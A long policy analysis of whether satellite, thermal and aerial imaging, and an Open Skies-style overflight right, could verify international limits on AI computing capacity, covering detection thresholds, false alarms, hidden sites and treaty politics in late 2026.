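Overhead images of a finished hall don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the site's owner, its opening date and the chips the company was buying at the time. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, in one note about an xAI site, Epoch AI estimated that 110,000 chips were working, partly because the turbines looked connected and partly because of Musk's posts on social media. This method works well enough for companies that advertise their purchases, but a government hiding a data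 centre would not announce its chips and might have obtained them through intermediaries.

Images taken before the roof goes on can help a little. The foundations may show where the builders plan to put the rows of racks, and an analyst can use the layout to estimate how many racks the hall will hold. Observation flights can't photograph this layout once the roof is finished, but satellite companies keep archives of images taken during construction.

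Aerial images also cannot show a data centre's workload. Cooling equipment indicates a site's potential peak power use, but average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. An image cannot show how fast the fans are turning, and cars outside show only that staff are probably at work. Even an analyst who could measure electricity use perfectly would not know what the chips were working on.

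An analyst also cannot see who is using the machines. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from other firms, often under secret terms. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative". If an agreement set limits for particular developers, observers would need contracts or records to find out whose limit a data centre counted towards.

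Some halls lack even the usual clues about power. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it, yet one data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large chillers are hard to hide. The argument is sound for the largest sites that use chillers, but an owner willing to spread the chips out may have other choices.

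Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing, raised similar doubts in late 2024. According to FAS, they argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are and how much power they use. FAS accepts that a camera cannot see chips indoors, but says analysts can still use images to check construction and visible equipment independently of the owner, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

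This reply mostly defends a different use of the images. Ajman and Memphis support what FAS says about construction and outdoor equipment, but neither case resolves the doubts about chips. Each side is partly right about power, since Epoch AI can often estimate a site's capacity fairly well without knowing how much of it the owner is using.

### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal satellites might narrow that gap. HAQAST (2025), a NASA team that applies satellite data to air quality and health, did an exploratory study of a data centre in Atlanta using heat images from Landsat 8. A single Landsat pixel is at least 60 metres wide, so it can mix the heat of a hall with that of its chillers and car park.

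SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper images. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas. About 300 of its pixels would fit inside one 60-metre pixel, and this resolution is enough to distinguish cooling systems and substations from the buildings around them. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, probably took the image in 2023, before failing that December. SatVu had no working satellite when the law center wanted to know which turbines were running in April 2025.

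Its replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026). The World Meteorological Organization's satellite database listed it as operational in July (WMO, *HOTSAT-2*). SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's first three images, of two oil refineries and a gas plant. The satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu also states that the gas plant, in Australia, was running at half capacity, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

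SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the same technique can show when a data centre starts operating. This is plausible, since chillers and transformers warm up when a site begins to draw power, and FAS expects useful details to be visible at 3.5-metre resolution. But SatVu is advertising a product, and FAS lists thermal images of working data centres as a subject for future research. Calculating how many megawatts a building is using is also much harder than detecting a warm chiller, because sunshine, wind and equipment type all affect the chiller's temperature.

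Bitcoin mines and AI data centres also need similar cooling equipment. An analyst with a thermal image as sharp as the one of Rockdale could tell that a site was busy, but would need other information to know which kind of site it was.

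## Detection tests and models: finding AI data centres nobody has declared

The analysts who studied Ajman and Memphis already knew where the sites were. Someone looking for undeclared sites has to search a whole country without knowing whether it contains any. If the search finds nothing, the state may have no undeclared sites, or the searcher may have missed one.

### Why limits depend on the search

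A country could obey a limit on computing capacity at every declared site and break it at an undeclared one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory therefore treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task from monitoring declared sites and tracking newly made chips. They expect the search to be the first of the three to fail as smaller sites begin to matter, which would leave inspectors seeing only the capacity that each state chose to show them.

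Tracking chips would make the search easier, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it to "hoping to detect secret data centers". Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. If governments followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement. But a sales record identifies only a chip's buyer, who could have put it in any building.

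Even an imperfect search can deter cheating, as UNIDIR noted. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* expresses this with a rule from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a government would lose four times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 25 per cent should deter it. But a government that expects advanced AI to bring a decisive military advantage might accept a very high risk of exposure.

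### Clymer's image classifier

The main public evidence that images can reveal an unknown AI site comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test and none of the smaller ones. It missed four sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

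Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample. A program that could recognise half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen, so the result is weak evidence that small sites are impossible to find. The test also does not show that detection starts at 10 megawatts, because the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The program might have recognised a 6-megawatt site.

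Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites, and the perfect score is weaker evidence if there were only a few. If there were ten, a program that normally recognises three-quarters of large sites would still find all of them about 6 per cent of the time. If there were fifty, it would almost never find them all.

Their account also omits the false-alarm rate. A program that labelled every building a data centre would find all the large sites too, but would be useless for a search. Clymer could also score the program only on sites already identified, which probably stand out more than undiscovered ones.

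Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 megawatts, rests on this one analysis. They argue that the analysis shows detection is possible at that size, but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

### What distinguishes sites of different sizes

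There is also a physical reason to expect small sites to be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment of three sizes of data centre with that on ordinary American buildings, using manufacturers' designs and a 2018 government survey.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
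| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Buildings that small rarely need large cooling towers, so one that has them looks odd from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment could belong to a hotel, and at 100 it could belong to almost any business. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection degrades sharply below 10,000.

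The survey figures support this conclusion less clearly than they seem to. About 3 per cent of smaller buildings have a cooling tower, which is also roughly the share of all commercial buildings that have a central chiller. Out of 100,000 smaller buildings, about 3,000 would have a tower. An analyst therefore has to notice that the towers are too big for the building, which is a finer judgement than noticing the towers at all. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is possible because the towers on ordinary buildings are usually compact rooftop models.

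The Federation of American Scientists was more cautious about size, since its guide to visible features started at 50 to 100 megawatts.

Aircraft can help with doubtful cases. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft can record details a few centimetres across and photograph a building from the side, which might show what kind of chiller it has. But aircraft can observe only the outside, so the extra detail is little use for a site whose exterior has nothing distinctive. A treaty might also limit image resolution, as the Open Skies Treaty did at 30 centimetres.

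A state can also refuse aircraft access to its airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states are the most likely to run a large hidden site. Satellites are therefore better suited to the initial search.

### How many sites and chips there are

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 per cent confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They put the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, at 10,000 to 30,000. They thought their estimate for large sites was probably too low, because it left out many data centres that companies run for themselves and many in China. After three years of rapid construction, it is now even further below the actual number.

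These totals cover data centres of all kinds, so a searcher who found every one would still have to work out which held AI chips. Other buildings use electricity in much the same way. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Electricity records could help a searcher narrow the list, but only if the power companies shared them.

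The most thorough public catalogue of AI sites, Epoch AI's, is much shorter. It covers 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. They average about 157 megawatts, nearly sixteen times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that these sites held about three million advanced AI chips, or 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million.

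By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure is a share of chips rather than computing capacity, so the difference between the two does not mean that coverage tripled in five months. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, where the chips tend to be more powerful, so its share of capacity should be higher than its share of chips.

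Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, so neither percentage measures how well images work in a search. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. The researchers then looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Another time, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre nearby.

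These cases show that an analyst can find an unfamiliar site after narrowing the search to a county or a business park, but not that anyone could find one by searching a whole country without a tip. Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites, and warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing capacity.

Sales data can also be used to estimate how much could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

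The limit is loose, since a million chips would fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. It also assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden. Epoch AI could name the owners of nearly sixteen million chips, but its catalogue located only about three million, so a company or government could have moved some of the rest to an undeclared site without changing the ownership figures.

### Why most alarms would be false

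An example with invented figures shows how far false alarms could outnumber real finds. A country has a million buildings, five of which are hidden data centres. A program recognises all five, but it also flags one in every thousand ordinary buildings by mistake:

999,995 ÷ 1,000 = about 1,000 false alarms

5 ÷ (1,000 + 5) = about 0.5 per cent

Only one flagged building in about 200 is a data centre, even though the program is right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary buildings. On that evidence, no government could reasonably accuse another of cheating. The program is still useful because it narrows a million buildings to about a thousand worth a closer look.

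A second source of evidence could shorten the list further. Suppose electricity records rule out 99 of every 100 false alarms and keep all five real sites. Inspectors could then visit the remaining five data centres and about ten ordinary buildings. This calculation works only if errors in the two sources are unrelated. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and also uses a lot of power around the clock, so it could easily be mistaken for an AI data centre in both.

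Aircraft could make the second check instead. At the Open Skies rate of 30 to 50 sites per flight, a thousand suspect buildings would take between 20 and 34 flights, fewer than the yearly quota of 42 for Russia and Belarus. Repeating the search every few months would leave no flights for anything else.

A real country may have many more buildings than the one in the example. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) puts the number of American buildings in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, at over 64 million. One false alarm per thousand buildings would produce 64,000 suspects. Even at 50 per flight, photographing them all would take 1,280 flights, or about thirty years under a quota of 42 flights a year. Analysts could leave out houses and sheds, but they would still need a program that made far fewer mistakes.

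That paper used aerial and satellite images to check the addresses of known large data centres. It warns that images can be out of date and may not show recently built sites. Anyone searching for hidden sites would therefore have to repeat the work with new images, and each round could produce new false alarms.

For these reasons, images are best used to choose sites for someone else to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly describes satellite and aerial images as especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. A searcher with no right to inspect would need another way to check the sites, such as records from equipment suppliers or information from people who worked there.

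### When a state is hiding the site

The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that observers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The top of the range is about half the number of chips attributed to Colossus in Memphis.

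No published test supports this range, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is very uncertain. Better tests would help, but researchers cannot easily obtain a fair sample of hidden data centres. One team could disguise mock sites and another could look for them, though the result would depend on each team's effort and budget.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much computing capacity could escape detection by any method. Its scenario assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, and that both governments carry out their plans competently. According to a comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

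*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, describes the estimate more optimistically, as an ability to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group's median estimate of the remaining, diverted capacity is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre it knows of by computing capacity. This is a small percentage only because the scenario assumes that the world will have far more chips than it has now.

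Unlike Clymer's test, this estimate includes evidence from customer records as well as images and covers chips that China might divide among several sites. It also depends heavily on judgement. The group's members had different intuitions about secret projects, and the group says it remains substantially uncertain.

### Falling computing needs

The size of site worth hiding depends on how much computing an agreement allows. Treaty proposals often limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

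An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 30 per cent of that during training, an assumption made here for illustration, the time needed to reach a limit is:

days = limit ÷ (number of chips × 0.3 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
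| 10,000 | 2 days | 19 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 19 days | 6 months | 53 years |
| 100 | 6 months | 5 years | Over 500 years |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations in a reasonable time, a state would need a site with about 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. To exceed a limit of 10²⁴, it could use 1,000 H100s for less than three weeks in a building with the cooling equipment of a hotel. Images are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lower limit and the monitoring of clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small to recognise from the air.

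Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement's limits may have to fall over time to keep covering them. If the requirement halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a model that needed 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 after about three years and 1,000 after less than seven.

Better chips add to the problem because they let a data centre hold more computing power without making it any easier to see. At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site in 2028, a 10-megawatt data centre could hold nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the number in Koopmanschap and Barten's example.

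Several small sites may also be able to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that if this technique improves, it could become necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of what one site might contribute. A country could then break a limit without building any site above 10 megawatts.

*Introducing Plan A* argues that agreements between countries that do not trust each other will become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The essay suggests governments may have a few decades before this becomes pressing. If computing needs halved every year, satellite images would much sooner stop being a reliable way to find the relevant sites.

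## The argument from precedent: would an overflight right help verify limits on AI?

Satellite images could narrow a country's buildings down to a list of possible data centres, but someone would still have to check the list. Aircraft could do some of that checking if governments allowed the flights. Governments have opened Antarctica and their own territory to observation aircraft before, and the argument from precedent is that they might do the same for data centres.

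### What published proposals ask for

Most people who design AI agreements want overhead images, but few seem to have thought about a right of overflight. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found satellite surveillance in six, five of which also include surveillance from aircraft.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the eight, lists satellites and "other forms of aerial observation" among the methods that a country can use without anyone's approval. This is true of satellites, but an aircraft needs permission to enter another country's airspace.

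The same problem affects the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. It counts satellite and aerial sensing as national technical means, and it borrows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's promises to use such means lawfully and not to impede them. Since unauthorised overflight breaks international law, these promises would help an aircraft only if it stayed outside the other country's airspace and observed from the side. Yet Scher and colleagues want officials at every major data centre on the treaty's first day, "supported by aerial surveillance", to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Foreign aircraft would need the host's consent to provide this surveillance, and the draft does not appear to set terms for that consent.

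Scher and Thiergart treat satellites as a tool of national intelligence and leave out aircraft. They doubt that images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods, which are either too limited to settle any question alone or too easy to evade. Its six main methods rely on security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one layer of verification and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already has a team of image analysts.

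None of these proposals appears to include a procedure for flights with the observed country's consent, and no one seems to have published a proposal called "Open Skies for AI". The closest is a passage in the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that cites the Open Skies Treaty as an example of how states verify agreements.

### How far the comparison holds

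Much of what worried members of the Open Skies Treaty stood in the open. A government that photographed a hundred tanks near its border had learned something important, even if it could not tell what they were for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some weapons are easier to verify than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers.

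The agreement's limits determine which of the two a data centre resembles more. If the agreement caps a country's total computing capacity, every large data centre counts towards the cap, whatever its chips are doing, so a photograph of one is useful in much the same way as a photograph of a silo. If the agreement bans only certain training runs, a photograph shows only a building where a violation might be taking place. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of rule. It bans large training runs, but it also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, so an undeclared data centre would itself be a violation.

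| | Forces observed under the Open Skies Treaty | Antarctic stations | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a camera records | Vehicles, aircraft, ships and bases | Buildings, fuel tanks and antennas | Halls, cooling equipment and power supply |
| What it misses | Plans and intentions | The contents of buildings | The chips, their users and their work |
| Number of sites | Many | 76 stations | Hundreds or thousands above 10 MW, counting all data centres |
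| Usual owner | The state | The state | A company |
| Main secrets | Military | Few | Commercial, and sometimes military |
| What a state gets in return | Flights over its rivals' forces | The same right over everyone's stations | Flights over its rivals' companies |

Antarctica is a weak precedent for governments' willingness to accept flights. The Soviet Union agreed to them there because they would not cross its own territory or reveal anything it needed to hide, whereas data centres are valuable and on national territory. But the Antarctic flights are closer in purpose to what an AI agreement would need than flights under the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, because flights over data centres would also have to check compliance with a rule. *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2021) describes the 1992 treaty as a "stand alone" agreement, not tied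 to the verification of any other. Its flights could succeed by reassuring people.

Private ownership also changes the bargain. NATO (1989), in its position on President Bush's proposal, described states opening their airspace to one another to build confidence about "their military activities". Each government would expose its own forces and learn about its rivals' forces. With data centres, a company would bear much of the exposure, while its government would receive the reassurance. Daley adds that laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers, each with its own secrets to protect, would carry out much of what states promised.

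This is less of an obstacle to flights than to inspections. A government controls the airspace above a company's building and can admit an aircraft without the company's agreement. xAI had no say in the flights over Memphis. Inspectors need the owner to let them into the building, and many countries would need a new law to oblige the owner to do so.

In the likely exchange between the United States and China, Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from equal numbers of flights, as Dulles expected of the original plan in 1955. Journalists, permit records and company announcements already reveal a great deal about American data centres. The Federation of American Scientists names China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as less transparent countries where images would be particularly useful. The imbalance should be smaller this time, because satellites have already photographed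 Chinese sites.

Governments may also care less about limits on AI than about limits on nuclear arms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that AI and nuclear agreements would share several problems, including the need to restrict companies, protect secrets and count items with civilian uses across a whole country. But according to the paper, states were less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though this would probably change if the dangers became more pressing.

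### What flights could add

Countries without good satellites or intelligence services have the most to gain from an overflight right. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they could rely on stronger states instead. A third country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, for example, because doing so would be in America's interest. This would fail if the two powers reached a private understanding, or if one made an accusation that nobody else could check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not help these countries much, since it expressly guarantees only the United States and China access to everything its technical body learns. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that under Open Skies rules, every member can buy the images from a flight.

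Opponents can reply that any government may buy satellite images too, which is a good answer for ordinary photographs. The answer is weaker when a government has to persuade others, because an accused country can dismiss a commercial image more easily than one its own officials helped to process.

Aircraft can also obtain better images than satellites. Besides photographing a building from the side, a crew can use a sharper thermal camera. The best commercial thermal satellite has pixels 3.5 metres wide. If an aircraft's pixels were half a metre wide, roughly what the Open Skies Treaty would allow, the same patch of ground would contain far more of them:

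(3.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 49 pixels

An analyst might then be able to tell which chillers in a row were running. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips never stop. An afternoon flight and another before dawn could test this at a suspect building. A bakery that worked nights might look warm on one flight and cool on the other. A steady temperature would not prove that a building held AI chips, since a cryptocurrency mine could look the same.

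A flight could also lead to an inspection that a government might otherwise block. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection requires the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. If both agreed to one, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a party can make observation flights within its quota without a vote. An AI agreement could extend this principle by requiring the host to accept an inspection after certain findings from the air.

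Flights would help inspectors choose where to go as well. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. With the 42 flights a year that the Open Skies Treaty allotted to Russia and Belarus, and 30 to 50 sites per flight, crews could photograph:

42 × 30 = 1,260 sites, or 42 × 50 = 2,100 sites

That is 63 to 105 buildings for every one that inspectors could enter. Satellite images could serve the same purpose, and the agreement could also let them trigger inspections, but only if the parties could agree in advance on whose images to trust.

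Finally, a government can refuse a flight, which tells the other parties something about its willingness to be observed that satellites can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections, or as a violation in its own right. The Open Skies record suggests that a refusal is a clear signal only when the treaty leaves few plausible excuses for it, since members spent years disputing whether Russia's restrictions were lawful.

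### The case against

The simplest objection is that satellites can already do most of this. They give no three-day warning, need no airfield and cannot be turned away. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite could have counted the turbines in Memphis. American officials made the same argument when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and commercial satellites have improved since. Supporters of flights can answer that the thermal imaging company SatVu had no working satellite when people in Memphis needed to know which turbines were running. It now has one in orbit, but its images, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, show much less detail than an aircraft's could, and clouds can block the view. But for a large power with its own satellites, the extra detail might not be worth admitting foreign aircraft.

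The second objection is that a map of data centres could be used to target them. Soviet officials raised this objection about factories in the 1950s, and American officials raised it about power stations and ports in 2020. In 2016 Admiral Haney worried about "the vulnerabilities exposed by exploitation of this data" (quoted by the Stimson Center from the New York Times). The proposals for AI give grounds for this fear. As a last resort, the draft by Scher and colleagues would permit "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" when there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. A government that signed would therefore be helping to map its data centres for countries that might later attack them under the same agreement.

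The locations of the largest data centres are already well known, because the sites cannot move, satellites photograph them regularly, and Epoch AI publishes a catalogue. Aircraft would reveal more, since detailed thermal images could show which parts of a site were in use and which equipment it depended on. The treaty could limit the resolution of the images or restrict who received them, but a resolution limit strict enough to hide vulnerable equipment might also hide the chillers that analysts wanted to count.

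Scher and colleagues openly include the threat of force because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement. The threat might deter some violations, but it would also give a government that feared attack a reason to put its data centres underground, even if it meant to comply. Its sites would then be harder to check, and it would look guilty. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction among the ways to evade remote sensing, along with pumping waste heat into a large body of water. The draft prohibits deliberate concealment but does not explain whether a government may bury a data centre to protect it from attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty avoided part of this problem by exempting existing construction practices from its ban on concealment, an exemption the draft lacks.

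The third objection is that the most important facts are indoors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method it describes depends on special verification hardware inside the data centres. If this hardware worked, a flight over a declared site would add very little. Supporters can fairly answer that a device inside a known building cannot find an unknown one. But aircraft could find only some unknown buildings, since small sites look ordinary from outside and well-hidden ones may not be visible at all. Flights would be most useful for the fairly narrow group of sites that are big enough to have distinctive equipment but not hidden well enough to conceal it.

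That group might be larger than it sounds, because hiding a big site is expensive and involves many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a government that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have experience with such work, so the government would probably have to hire one of them, and any of its employees might talk. Imperfect observation can therefore make other methods more effective by forcing a cheating state to take greater risks.

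Daley argues that better analysis helps an observer detect violations but also reveals more about everything else in the images. A country has to consider both what a rival can see today and what it might extract from stored pictures in ten years' time. So the country restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and the rival then demands more access. Flights over data centres would be prone to this cycle because a camera aimed at one building also records the roads, factories and military bases around it.

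### A possible flight right

The following sketch is an inference from these arguments and the history of the two treaties, not a summary of anyone's proposal. It assumes that states have already agreed to limit computing capacity.

1. **Declared sites.** Each state would report the location, owner and power capacity of every data centre above 10 megawatts, whether or not it held AI chips. That is roughly the size at which images begin to be useful. Some of these sites would run classified government networks, as Scher and Thiergart warn, so a state could declare a site as sensitive and allow observation only from outside.
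2. **Area and quotas.** Crews could fly over any part of the country, because flights limited to declared sites could never find an undeclared one. Quotas should follow each country's declared computing capacity, not its size as under the Open Skies Treaty, with a minimum for every member. The first year should have extra flights, since the search would mainly be for chips that existed before the agreement.
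3. **Notice.** A crew would announce its arrival three days ahead, as under the Open Skies Treaty, but name the sites only on the day of the flight. Nobody can move a data hall in three days, but an operator can switch off chips in minutes, and a long warning would spoil the thermal images.
4. **Sensors.** Aircraft would carry an ordinary camera limited to 30 centimetres and a thermal camera limited to 50 centimetres, both of which could point sideways. Equipment for intercepting communications would be forbidden. Members of the Open Skies Treaty never agreed on how to test modern thermal cameras, so technical experts would have to settle this before the first flight.
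5. **Shared data.** Officials from both countries would process the images together. They would keep pictures of the chosen sites and erase the rest, which would reduce the incidental spying that worries Daley. Every member could have copies. The public would receive a short statement of what the crew had looked for and whether it had found anything, but not the detailed pictures.
6. **Follow-up visits.** If the images showed cooling or power equipment above an agreed size at an undeclared site, the host would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and no council could block the visit. The inspectors would establish only whether the building held AI chips and, if so, how many.
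7. **Refusals.** A host could postpone a flight only for safety and would have to offer another date within a week. After that, the observing party could announce the refusal publicly, and the agreement would count it as a violation.

The third and sixth items would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Air traffic controllers need to know a route in advance, and the host's air force would want to know it even more. Automatic visits would let a rival's inspectors into a building because of a photograph, and most cooling equipment that looked suspicious would probably turn out to be harmless. A state with many factories might face many pointless visits, so the agreement would still need an annual limit on visits.

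Even with better cameras, governments would have to decide how many visits were enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, for which inspectors were most needed.

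### Politics in late 2026

No government has agreed to a limit that such flights could verify. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they describe a possible path to it that starts with smaller steps. In the second stage, the United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres each year. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is more plausible than a cap. Each country would tell the other before starting a very large training run, but both could carry on developing AI. Even this might not appeal to a country that expected a decisive lead, since the warning would help its rival catch up.

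On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. American opposition makes binding limits unlikely for now. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

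Independent checks could eventually include observation from the air. But if the compact contains only general principles, a crew flying over a data centre would have no limit to compare its pictures with, and the flight could only build confidence. A few willing governments could still test the method by flying over data centres whose owners had agreed to let the crews check their conclusions afterwards. Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 400 trial flights before it took effect.
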